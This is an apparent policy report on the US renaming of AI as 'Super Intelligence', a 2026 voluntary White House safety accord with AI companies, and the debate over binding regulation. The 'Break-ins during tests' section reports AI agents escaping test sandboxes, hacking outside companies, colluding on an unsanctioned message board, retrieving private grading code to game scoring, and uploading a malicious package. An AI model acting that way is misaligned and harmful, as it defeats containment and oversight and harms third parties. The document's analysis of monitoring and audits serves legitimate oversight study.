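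The Justice Department's memo binds the department's lawyers, but not judges or opposing lawyers. Government lawyers will probably write "SI" while their opponents in the same case write "AI". Most judges will presumably use the term in the statute or contract they are interpreting.

California has refused to adopt the new name. On September 30, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that keeps state agencies using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella says this directly contradicts Trump's order. It does politically, but the two orders don't conflict in law, because Trump and Newsom are each instructing only their own officials. A company that sells software to both governments will have to fill in separate forms for each.

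### Companies and the press

The order doesn't bind private companies either, and only a few prominent people in the industry have taken up the name. Musk went furthest, saying in early October that SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI, though he gave no date (Reuters, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*, 2026). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "'artificial' is not a very flattering thing" (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, 2026). Trump makes the same argument, but few other business leaders have given a reason for preferring the name.

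Both men also own rocket companies with large federal contracts. They lose nothing by praising the president's preferred term, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their praise.

AFP's *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) names Meta as another early adopter, but Meta is a doubtful example because Zuckerberg was promoting "superintelligence" more than a year before Trump's speech. The industry usually uses both "AI" and "superintelligence". Microsoft AI, for example, published research on "medical superintelligence" in October 2026 and kept "AI" in its name.

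News organisations have mostly put "super intelligence" in quotation marks, which shows that the phrase is the government's and not the reporter's. AP, Reuters, AFP and Axios all did this when they reported on the change, and wrote "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their own sentences. So did Army Times, whose readers work for the department that had just renamed an office. Editors might drop the quotation marks if the term became ordinary English, but they hadn't by late November.

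### China, Russia and the allies

The United States and China announced the same agreement under different names. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, three days after the UN speech, and agreed to hold regular talks about the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

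The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was more careful, saying that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports. Respecting the formulation does not commit China to adopting it, and the spokesperson used "artificial intelligence" in the rest of the statement. The Chinese text of the agreement is better evidence of what Beijing accepted than the White House's account of the conversation.

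This difference could cause confusion in an emergency. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about what the White House called "SI incidents" and the State Council called "AI incidents". The order that defines Super Intelligence didn't exist yet, so a Chinese official who looked up the American term would have found only the researchers' meaning, which would cover almost no real incident. Diplomats can fix this with a shared definition, and presumably will.

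Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov objected to the change in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), calling American attempts to replace "generally accepted and clear terminology" a cause for concern. He saw them as a departure from keeping humans in control of important decisions and as part of a strategy to strengthen American technological dominance.

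Many American critics share the complaint about unclear terminology. The complaint about human control is weaker, since a new word in a press release doesn't transfer decisions from people to machines. The Russian state owns Sputnik, and Alimov had an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless, so the interview is good evidence of Moscow's official line but of little else.

America's allies use the old term in their laws and the names of their institutions. The European Union passed its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024 and would have to amend it to change the name. Britain's AI Security Institute was still publishing under that name in December 2026. The UN General Assembly voted in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a "Global Dialogue on AI Governance", neither of which the United States can rename alone. American diplomats can say "SI" in their own speeches, but they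 have to negotiate joint texts with governments that have no reason to change the term.

### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Trump had already used executive orders to rename the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, among other things. Those two changes turned out quite differently.

| | Gulf of America | Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Date of order | January 20, 2025 | September 5, 2025 |
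| What the order could change | The official name on federal maps and documents | A secondary title, with the legal name unchanged |
| Who adopted the name | Federal agencies, Google and Apple for users in the US, Florida's legislature, some oil companies | The department itself, and many companies that deal with it |
| Who didn't | Mexico, AP and many other news organisations | Congress, in the defense law it passed that December |
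| What happened to those who refused | The White House shut AP out of some events | The order set no penalty |

The Gulf's new name spread quickly because the government already had a system for distributing place names. The Board on Geographic Names keeps an official database, and Google's practice was to follow it, so Google didn't have to be persuaded that the new name was better. Once the entry changed, Google Maps showed "Gulf of America" to users in the United States. Users in Mexico still saw "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else saw both names.

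In a Marquette Law School poll shortly after the order, 71% of American adults opposed the change. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in May 2025 to write the name into law, voting 211 to 206.

The name "Department of War" spread for a different reason. People usually call an organisation what it calls itself, especially when they want something from it. In February 2026, during Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, Amodei still used "Department of War" in his public statement. Congress had less to gain from using the new name and kept "Department of Defense" in its annual defense law. Journalists could avoid the choice by writing "the Pentagon".

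The new name for AI has neither advantage, because companies have no official database to consult for the names of technologies, and no single organisation owns AI and can choose its name. Writers also have no neutral alternative as convenient as "the Pentagon", so they have to choose between the old name and the new one. Most already use the old name and can keep using it without effort.

A news organization that refuses to adopt a new name can lose access to the White House, as AP did in 2025. That January, it advised its journalists to keep using the name Gulf of Mexico while acknowledging Trump's new name. In February the White House began excluding AP's reporters from the Oval Office and Air Force One because of that choice. AP sued, and in April a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the White House couldn't admit some journalists to such spaces and exclude others because of their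 viewpoint. But in June a divided appeals panel let the White House keep AP out of most of the smaller spaces while the case continued.

That history makes Trump's post about "the enemy" easier to take seriously. He didn't say what would happen to people who keep using the old term, and the order contains no penalty. Stanciuc points out that courts limit how far a government can pressure the press and companies over their words. For example, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. The White House has more freedom to decide whom it invites, as its exclusion of AP showed. Other outlets were willing to take AP's place, but excluding everyone who writes "AI" would leave hardly any reporters to invite.

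### Whether the name will last

The new name plainly isn't "highly accepted" yet, although Trump says it is. It may still stick because the federal government writes and buys so much. Researchers who want grants learn to describe their work in the funder's language, and bidders copy phrases from the forms they fill in. Compliance staff at large companies will read the task force's guidance. If this goes on for several years, many people will use "SI" at work without an opinion about it, and children who enter a White House competition on Super Intelligence may grow up thinking the name is normal.

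Specialists can use a term like this for years without anyone else picking it up. In 2009 the Obama administration began to use "overseas contingency operations" for what George W. Bush had called the global war on terror. The phrase stayed in Pentagon budgets for more than a decade, and contractors and congressional staff used it every day. Almost everyone else said "the war in Afghanistan" or kept saying "the war on terror", because those terms were familiar and they had no need for a new one.

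"Super Intelligence" is shorter and more vivid than "overseas contingency operations", and Trump is much better at publicity than a budget office. But the earlier phrase had no other meaning, and people weren't already using the term it replaced dozens of times a day to talk about products on their phones. Judging by the first ten weeks, "Super Intelligence" seems more likely to stay in federal paperwork and among the people who handle it than to spread further. Officials mostly use it, as do a few executives with business in Washington, but most other people still say "artificial intelligence".

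Adoption of the name by people with nothing to gain from the White House would be much more telling than its use on more agency websites, which would happen whichever view is right. For instance, a large newspaper could drop the quotation marks, or a company could use "SI" in advertisements in Germany or Japan. Musk's promise is a small test of the same kind, since he owns the company and can change its name whenever he likes. The names of future research projects would also be a good measure. If half of those on the Energy Department's next list still contain "AI", the scientists haven't adopted their funder's term.

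Congress could make the new name more likely to last by putting it into law. Otherwise, the name will be most at risk in January 2029, when a new president takes office and could revoke the order. A president from either party might leave it in place to avoid another round of editing. If officials went back to "AI" even with the order in place, that would show they had used the new name only because they were told to.

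## The White House accord and the case for cooperation over regulation

Trump and six executives signed the White House accord on September 29, after a lunch whose guests differed widely on how dangerous the technology is.

### The luncheon

*'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) describes a seating chart, posted by Trump on Truth Social, that placed Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right and Elon Musk on his left. Vice President Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Johnson said he had been urging such a meeting for weeks.

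Earlier in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the leading firms to slow down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also wanted to let safety measures catch up. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

The accord opens with Huang and Zuckerberg's position that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The signatories promise nothing about the pace of development. Amodei signed anyway, but told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,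 2026).

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed, although none of the promises requires the government to do anything.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch but didn't sign the accord. Both companies train their own large models, so the accord doesn't even cover every developer represented at the lunch.

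Trump also told reporters that the executives had agreed to win over communities that oppose new data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs, but the accord doesn't include that promise.

### The four layers

Basu called the document a one-page pact, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted two pages, including the signature page. *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), by Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, gives its subtitle as "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" and describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to set up four layers of controls and audits.

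The first layer is internal controls. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Monitoring during training is useful because a model can do damage before it is released. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity (preventing the misuse of dangerous organisms) and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Mascellino connects this phrase to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments.

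For the second layer, the company assigns an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Banks have had a similar arrangement for years. Traders manage their own risks, a risk department oversees them, and internal auditors check both.

The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Read literally, this is a modest standard, because the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to check its agents' activity once a month and does so, an auditor could report that the control operates as intended, even though a month between checks is far too long.

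The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. The engineers who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor all report to it, so directors can hear about a problem from three sources, and managers can't easily hide an auditor's findings from them. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes whatever the others find. The accord doesn't require the committee to report to the government or the public.

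Besides the four layers, the companies promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would take them whether or not a law required it. That wording allows for legislation without committing any company to support a particular bill.

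Trump told reporters that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement within days, after consulting the industry, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The commitments in the accord include neither the committee nor the overseer.

### One fault, four layers

Suppose a company is testing whether an unreleased model can break into computers. Engineers build a fake corporate network for it to attack, but a wrong firewall setting leaves the test machine connected to the internet. The model can't get into the fake network, so it goes online and uses a leaked password to log in to a real software supplier's server.

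The company's monitoring software should detect a connection to an address that isn't on the permitted list. It alerts an engineer, who stops the test, disconnects the machine and saves the logs. The engineers read the logs to find out whether the model had evidence that the server was real. If the model had that evidence and continued anyway, the company has an alignment problem as well as a firewall problem.

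The internal team investigates why the controls didn't prevent this. It finds that nobody was required to check the firewall before a test and that the alert took 40 minutes to reach anyone. It also searches the logs of older tests and finds two earlier connections that the software missed. The engineers add a firewall check and a faster alert, and the internal team confirms that both work.

An outside auditor arrives some months later. A good one would set up a test machine with the same wrong setting, without warning the engineers, and time their reaction. But the accord also allows a less thorough auditor to read the incident report, see that the company had closed the case, and move on.

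The board committee then gets all three accounts. If the engineers describe one incident and the internal team describes three, the directors know what to ask about. They could insist that managers finish the repairs before any more hacking tests, even if this delays a release by several weeks.

Several layers of checking can catch far more faults than one, if they don't all fail for the same reason. If the engineers, the internal team and the auditor each had an independent 70% chance of noticing a fault, all three would miss only 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three relied on the same logs, and 10% of faults left no trace there, the share missed would rise to about 12%. An auditor who runs separate tests is therefore much more useful than one who rereads the company's records.

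### What the text leaves out

The same imagined incident exposes several gaps in the accord:

- **Deadlines.** The signatories didn't set a date for having the layers in place, or a time limit for repairing a fault. The company could leave the firewall problem for a year.
- **The auditor.** The accord doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications, how often the audits take place or what the auditor may see. It also doesn't stop a company from choosing an auditor that earns most of its income from other work for the company. American law restricts such conflicts for the accountants who audit public companies.
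- **Publication.** Nobody has to publish the audit or even a summary of it. Nor does the company have to tell the supplier that a model got into its server.
- **Power to stop a release.** The internal team and the auditor can report a fault but can't hold back a model because of it. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the fault, which might imply a power to delay, but the accord doesn't grant one.
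- **Definitions.** Each company can decide which of its models are frontier models and which directors are independent. The second point is awkward at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director.
- **Consequences.** The accord sets no penalty for breaking the promises and no procedure for withdrawing from them.

One page can't settle all of this, and the companies could fill in some of the details at their regular meetings. Johnson called the day's discussion a "first step". But the signatories said the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and it is hard to see how the public could gain much confidence from audits it can't read.

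An earlier voluntary agreement was better on this point. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models before release and would publish reports on the models' capabilities and limitations. The new accord improves on the internal oversight in that agreement, which didn't require a board committee or a separate team to check the controls.

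### The case for cooperation

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and there is a reasonable argument for that description. Well-known executives personally signed a public document, so rivals and customers can hold the signature against a company that skips its audits. A company that wants hospitals and banks to use its models has a lot to lose from that. At the lunch, Huang gave the commercial reason, "Safety is how trust is earned", which Basu treated as the motto of the day.

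Concern for reputation is most likely to make companies keep their promises when outsiders can see whether they have. Restaurants take care with hygiene partly because customers notice when they fall ill, but few customers could tell whether an AI company's internal team had enough staff to do its job. Without published audits, a company could neglect the accord for a long time before its reputation suffered.

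The administration's stronger arguments are about what would happen if Congress or a new agency tried to do the job instead. Johnson told reporters that Congress had moved slowly. A Senate working group published 31 pages of principles in May 2024, and a House task force published its own proposals that December after almost a year of work. He said the laboratories had since advanced so far that much of this work was already obsolete, and that agreement in Congress had been "elusive".

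If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months through the two years that a major bill might take, AI models would manage tasks about 100 times longer by the time it passed than when work on it began. The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

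This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute. A threshold for computing power may be obsolete within a few years if developers find ways to train dangerous models with less of it. It is a weaker argument against rules on how companies organise themselves. The accord's four layers would have suited the models of 2024 as well as those of 2026, and they are unlikely to go out of date soon. A legislature could also put the general duties into law and let an agency update the details.

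Another argument is that the people who understand frontier models best already work for the companies that build them. They can see how a model behaves during training, which outsiders usually can't, and they can change a faulty control the same day. An inspector might spend months learning how one company's systems work, only for the company to replace them. Companies also sometimes act without being ordered to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, according to Kinnard, and Altman said in a television interview that the company was "pacing" its progress.

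Cooperation can also bring problems to light sooner. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine them for accidental violations they report promptly. Pilots report much that they would otherwise keep to themselves. An AI company might likewise tell a friendly official about a near miss that it would hide from a prosecutor.

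But the aviation system works alongside binding safety rules, and it gives pilots somewhere to send their reports. The accord has no equivalent. Governments can also hire their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, ran its own break-in tests on OpenAI's latest models. The companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them closely in writing the rules, but it doesn't mean that only the companies should apply them.

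Competition with China is part of nearly every version of the administration's case. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that Trump, whose advisers include Huang and David Sacks, wanted unfettered development to outpace China. If American developers had to wait three months for permission to release each model, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The United States might then lose military and economic advantages and much of its influence over how other countries use the technology. Washington can't regulate Chinese laboratories, so a strict American rule could slow the more careful developers without restricting the others.

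The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said on the day of the lunch, but a large lead makes a short delay less risky. Some rules would also cause hardly any delay. For example, publishing an audit the company has already paid for wouldn't keep a model off the market for three months. The argument is strongest against a licensing system in which officials must approve every release.

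Sacks emphasised responsibility when he wrote that the companies were "accepting" it. Advocates of self-regulation can reasonably add, though he didn't spell it out, that a company has more reason to be careful when it approves its own model, because it can't point to a government agency's approval if the model later does serious harm.

### Distrust of new regulators

Vance had expressed the administration's suspicion of regulation most sharply two weeks before the lunch, when he asked why leading AI companies wanted the government to regulate them (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). He had raised the same issue at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said officials should ask whether safety rules requested by a dominant company would benefit the public or the company.

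The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because it keeps competitors out. A firm with 500 lawyers can cope with a long licence application, but a start-up with 12 employees may give up. If the regulator also hires from the large firms and depends on them for information, it may come to share their view of the industry.

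In the same remarks, Vance also said he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules, provided the rules dealt with the risks and kept the United States ahead of China. The preference for cooperation he expressed on September 29 is compatible with a federal law that the industry is comfortable with.

Kratsios extended this distrust to international regulators when he warned the UN Security Council on September 23 against creating new ones. He also spoke about model testing and law enforcement, so he saw a role for government, mostly one that existing agencies could fill. A year earlier, he had told the council that he rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. For someone who distrusts a domestic regulator, an international one is worse because it would need agreement among many governments and might give China a say over American companies.

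Trump made a similar point about existing agencies after the lunch, saying that along with self-regulation, "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". Ordinary criminal law applies to people who use AI, but police and prosecutors mostly act after someone has done harm, while the accord's controls are supposed to prevent it.

The fear that large companies will capture a regulator also applies, perhaps more strongly, to voluntary agreements. The companies that signed the accord include the richest in the industry, and they will update the standards at meetings that nobody else has a right to attend. A public rule at least lets small companies see what they have to comply with. Smaller developers had already complained about a similar process in August, when the White House agreed a voluntary framework with the largest companies and kept its contents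 private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

### The orders behind the accord

The accord continues a policy that Trump had set out in two executive orders. The first, Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, targeted state AI laws. Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden AI companies, especially start-ups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the secretary of commerce to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

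Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, dealt with the security of frontier models and set up a voluntary review in which developers can let the government examine a model up to a month before release, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement for approval before release, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry".

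Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order. So did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, though with some criticism. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", which suggests that OpenAI didn't expect them to remain purely voluntary.

| | Order 14365 | Order 14409 | The accord |
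|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Main subject | State AI laws | Security of frontier models | Companies' internal oversight |
| What companies do | Nothing new | May offer models for review before release | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| What the federal government does | Challenges state laws | Reviews the models it receives | Nothing specified |
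| Whether companies must take part | Not applicable | No | No |

The June order and the accord complement each other fairly well. A government review shortly before release can show what a model can do, but it can't catch a model that broke out of a test three months earlier. The accord's controls are supposed to operate throughout training and after release. If a company took both seriously, officials would check its models and an auditor would check its procedures.

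The December order makes it more important that companies take their voluntary promises seriously. If Trump succeeded in removing the state laws before Congress passed a federal one, these promises would be the main US protection specifically against the risks of frontier models. All three documents leave room for an eventual federal law, so the practical disagreement is mainly about what should happen until one passes and how long that will take.

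### Since the signing

Investors welcomed the accord. At Tech Week in San Francisco in early October, venture capitalists and founders of AI companies were "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Most of them run or fund companies that would have to pay for stricter rules, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about whether the accord will make models safer.

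By early December, more than two months after the signing, none of the six companies was publicly known to have appointed an auditor, formed a board committee or attended a standards meeting because of the accord. They may have done some of this privately, since they don't have to announce it. Trump's promised committee may have become Clayton's Super Intelligence Task Force, but the accord gives the task force no role.

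Some of the companies already had parts of the structure. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on internal company data, which shows that a developer can give outsiders a close look at its work. But METR was studying the pace of research, not whether safety controls work.

Nvidia's obligations are especially unclear. The four layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also publishes its own models. If it doesn't consider those models to be at the frontier, it may have committed to little beyond attending the meetings.

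Each company could clear up much of the uncertainty by naming its auditor and the directors on its committee, and disclosing those names would not help a competitor build a better model.

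## The case for binding rules

Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", but he had written more forcefully a few months earlier. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic had first supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because the risks were too unclear to target precisely. "However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, and he called for "more serious and binding regulation". He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

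A transparency law requires a company to publish its safety procedures and report serious incidents, so a company with poor procedures can comply by describing them accurately. The kind of rule Amodei now wants would require the procedures to be good enough, as judged by someone outside the company.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will manage this by themselves. Suppose five developers would each accept a two-month delay for extra safety tests if the other four waited too. A company that waits alone loses customers, so nobody waits, even though all five would prefer that everyone did. A law can make all five wait, but a company can ignore the accord whenever a rival gets ahead.

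In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for any particular law, but they probably don't think the companies can set a safe pace alone.

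### Critics of the accord

"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that the companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Two weeks before the signing, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, had made a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He pointed to social media, where Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

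Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, welcomed the accord's outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This is the most practical of these criticisms because it would keep most of the accord and change who reads the audit. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the newspaper that the White House seemed to be showing that it was listening while keeping its view that regulation holds back innovation.

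Newsweek's commentary, as summarised in *Media Monitor*, objected to the phrase "morally binding", arguing that AI can't conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first point doesn't apply, because the accord binds executives, who can conceive of morality. The second is a fair doubt about incentives, best tested against the companies' record.

### Break-ins during tests

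The critics' most vivid evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when models from four of the six signatories got into outside computer systems during tests.

The largest incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

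Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. UK government testers separately reported a fifth case.

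Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems.

These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that reputation is enough. All four companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their models inside the test, and all four failed. None gained from the failures, so the problem was probably carelessness or haste more than greed. A rule requiring precautions can help with carelessness, just as building codes help with builders who don't mean any harm.

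The same incidents also lend the administration's position some support. Anthropic published an unflattering account of its own models, which is roughly what a supporter of self-policing would hope for. California's transparency law had been in force since January and didn't prevent the incidents. A supporter of stronger rules can reply, as Amodei does, that transparency was never going to be enough. But the failures happened during testing, so a law that only required approval before release might not have stopped them either. It could even make such accidents more common by requiring more hacking tests. A rule on how companies isolate models during testing would be the most directly relevant to these cases.

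After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted to add containment rules to a pending bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, said the escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

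### The warnings at OpenAI

According to Basu's summary of a New York Times report published on the day of the signing, OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins. If that is accurate, managers failed to act even though people at the company saw trouble coming.

OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee at the time, similar to the accord's fourth layer. The warnings may never have reached the committee, in which case the accord's direct reporting to directors would help. But if directors heard the warnings and let the work continue, another promise to have a committee would change very little, whereas a regulator with power over the company could have insisted that the work stop.

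The report is weaker evidence than the break-ins. Employees of any large company raise many concerns, most of which come to nothing, and the important one is much easier to recognise afterwards. The warnings would be stronger evidence if they described the fault that later let the agents out.

Concern about the industry wasn't confined to OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", The News International reported. One resignation doesn't establish what those people believe as a group.

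### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord is at least the third set of voluntary promises that leading AI companies have made to governments since 2023. Researchers have scored how well the companies kept the first two.

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden. Nvidia and seven others joined that September (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*), and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average score was about 50%.

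The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance. A company might protect its weights well and sensibly avoid describing how, so the scores probably understate what companies did. The scores are still a bad sign for the accord, because nobody can score a company that publishes nothing.

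The second set came from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, and Nvidia joined later, so all six signatories of the accord have made these promises before.

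*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most of the frameworks didn't specify what capabilities would lead the company to pause development, although specifying them was close to the central promise made in Seoul.

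The criteria were more demanding than anything the companies had signed, so a company that scored 35% had not necessarily broken 65% of its promises. Some lapses were clearer. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, said it would finish the framework within three months, and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing the model's safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

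Companies can also change a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It reasoned in part that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors kept going. That may well be right, but it is also the best argument for a law, since Anthropic was probably the company most inclined to keep such a pledge.

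On this record, companies usually publish something, often late, but are much less willing to commit to a specific burden. Neither study compared them with companies under a binding law, so the scores show how much voluntary promises left undone but not how much of that a law would have fixed.

### What polls show

Three quarters of Americans thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent major damage, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The News International. This result doesn't show whether they favored any particular remedy. The poll was published a week before the signing, so it can't reflect what people thought of the accord.

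Two polls from 2025 asked about government more directly:

- Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, offered a choice between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The rules won by 80% to 9%.
- The Pew Research Center, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked which worried people more, the government going too far in regulating AI or not going far enough. Not far enough won by 58% to 21%.

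Gallup's question is more useful because it included a drawback of the rules, and most people still chose them. But "rules" could mean almost anything to respondents. Someone worried about fake videos or stolen data could choose them without having any view on who should audit frontier models.

These numbers make it hard to argue that the public wants the industry left alone. They don't help much in choosing between bills, and Congress still hasn't passed one.

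### Three bills compared with the accord

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| | The accord | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
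|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Signed, voluntary | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| What a model has to satisfy | The company's own controls | No binding federal safety standard | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Who checks | An auditor the company chooses | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
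| Who can stop a release | Perhaps the board committee | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary |

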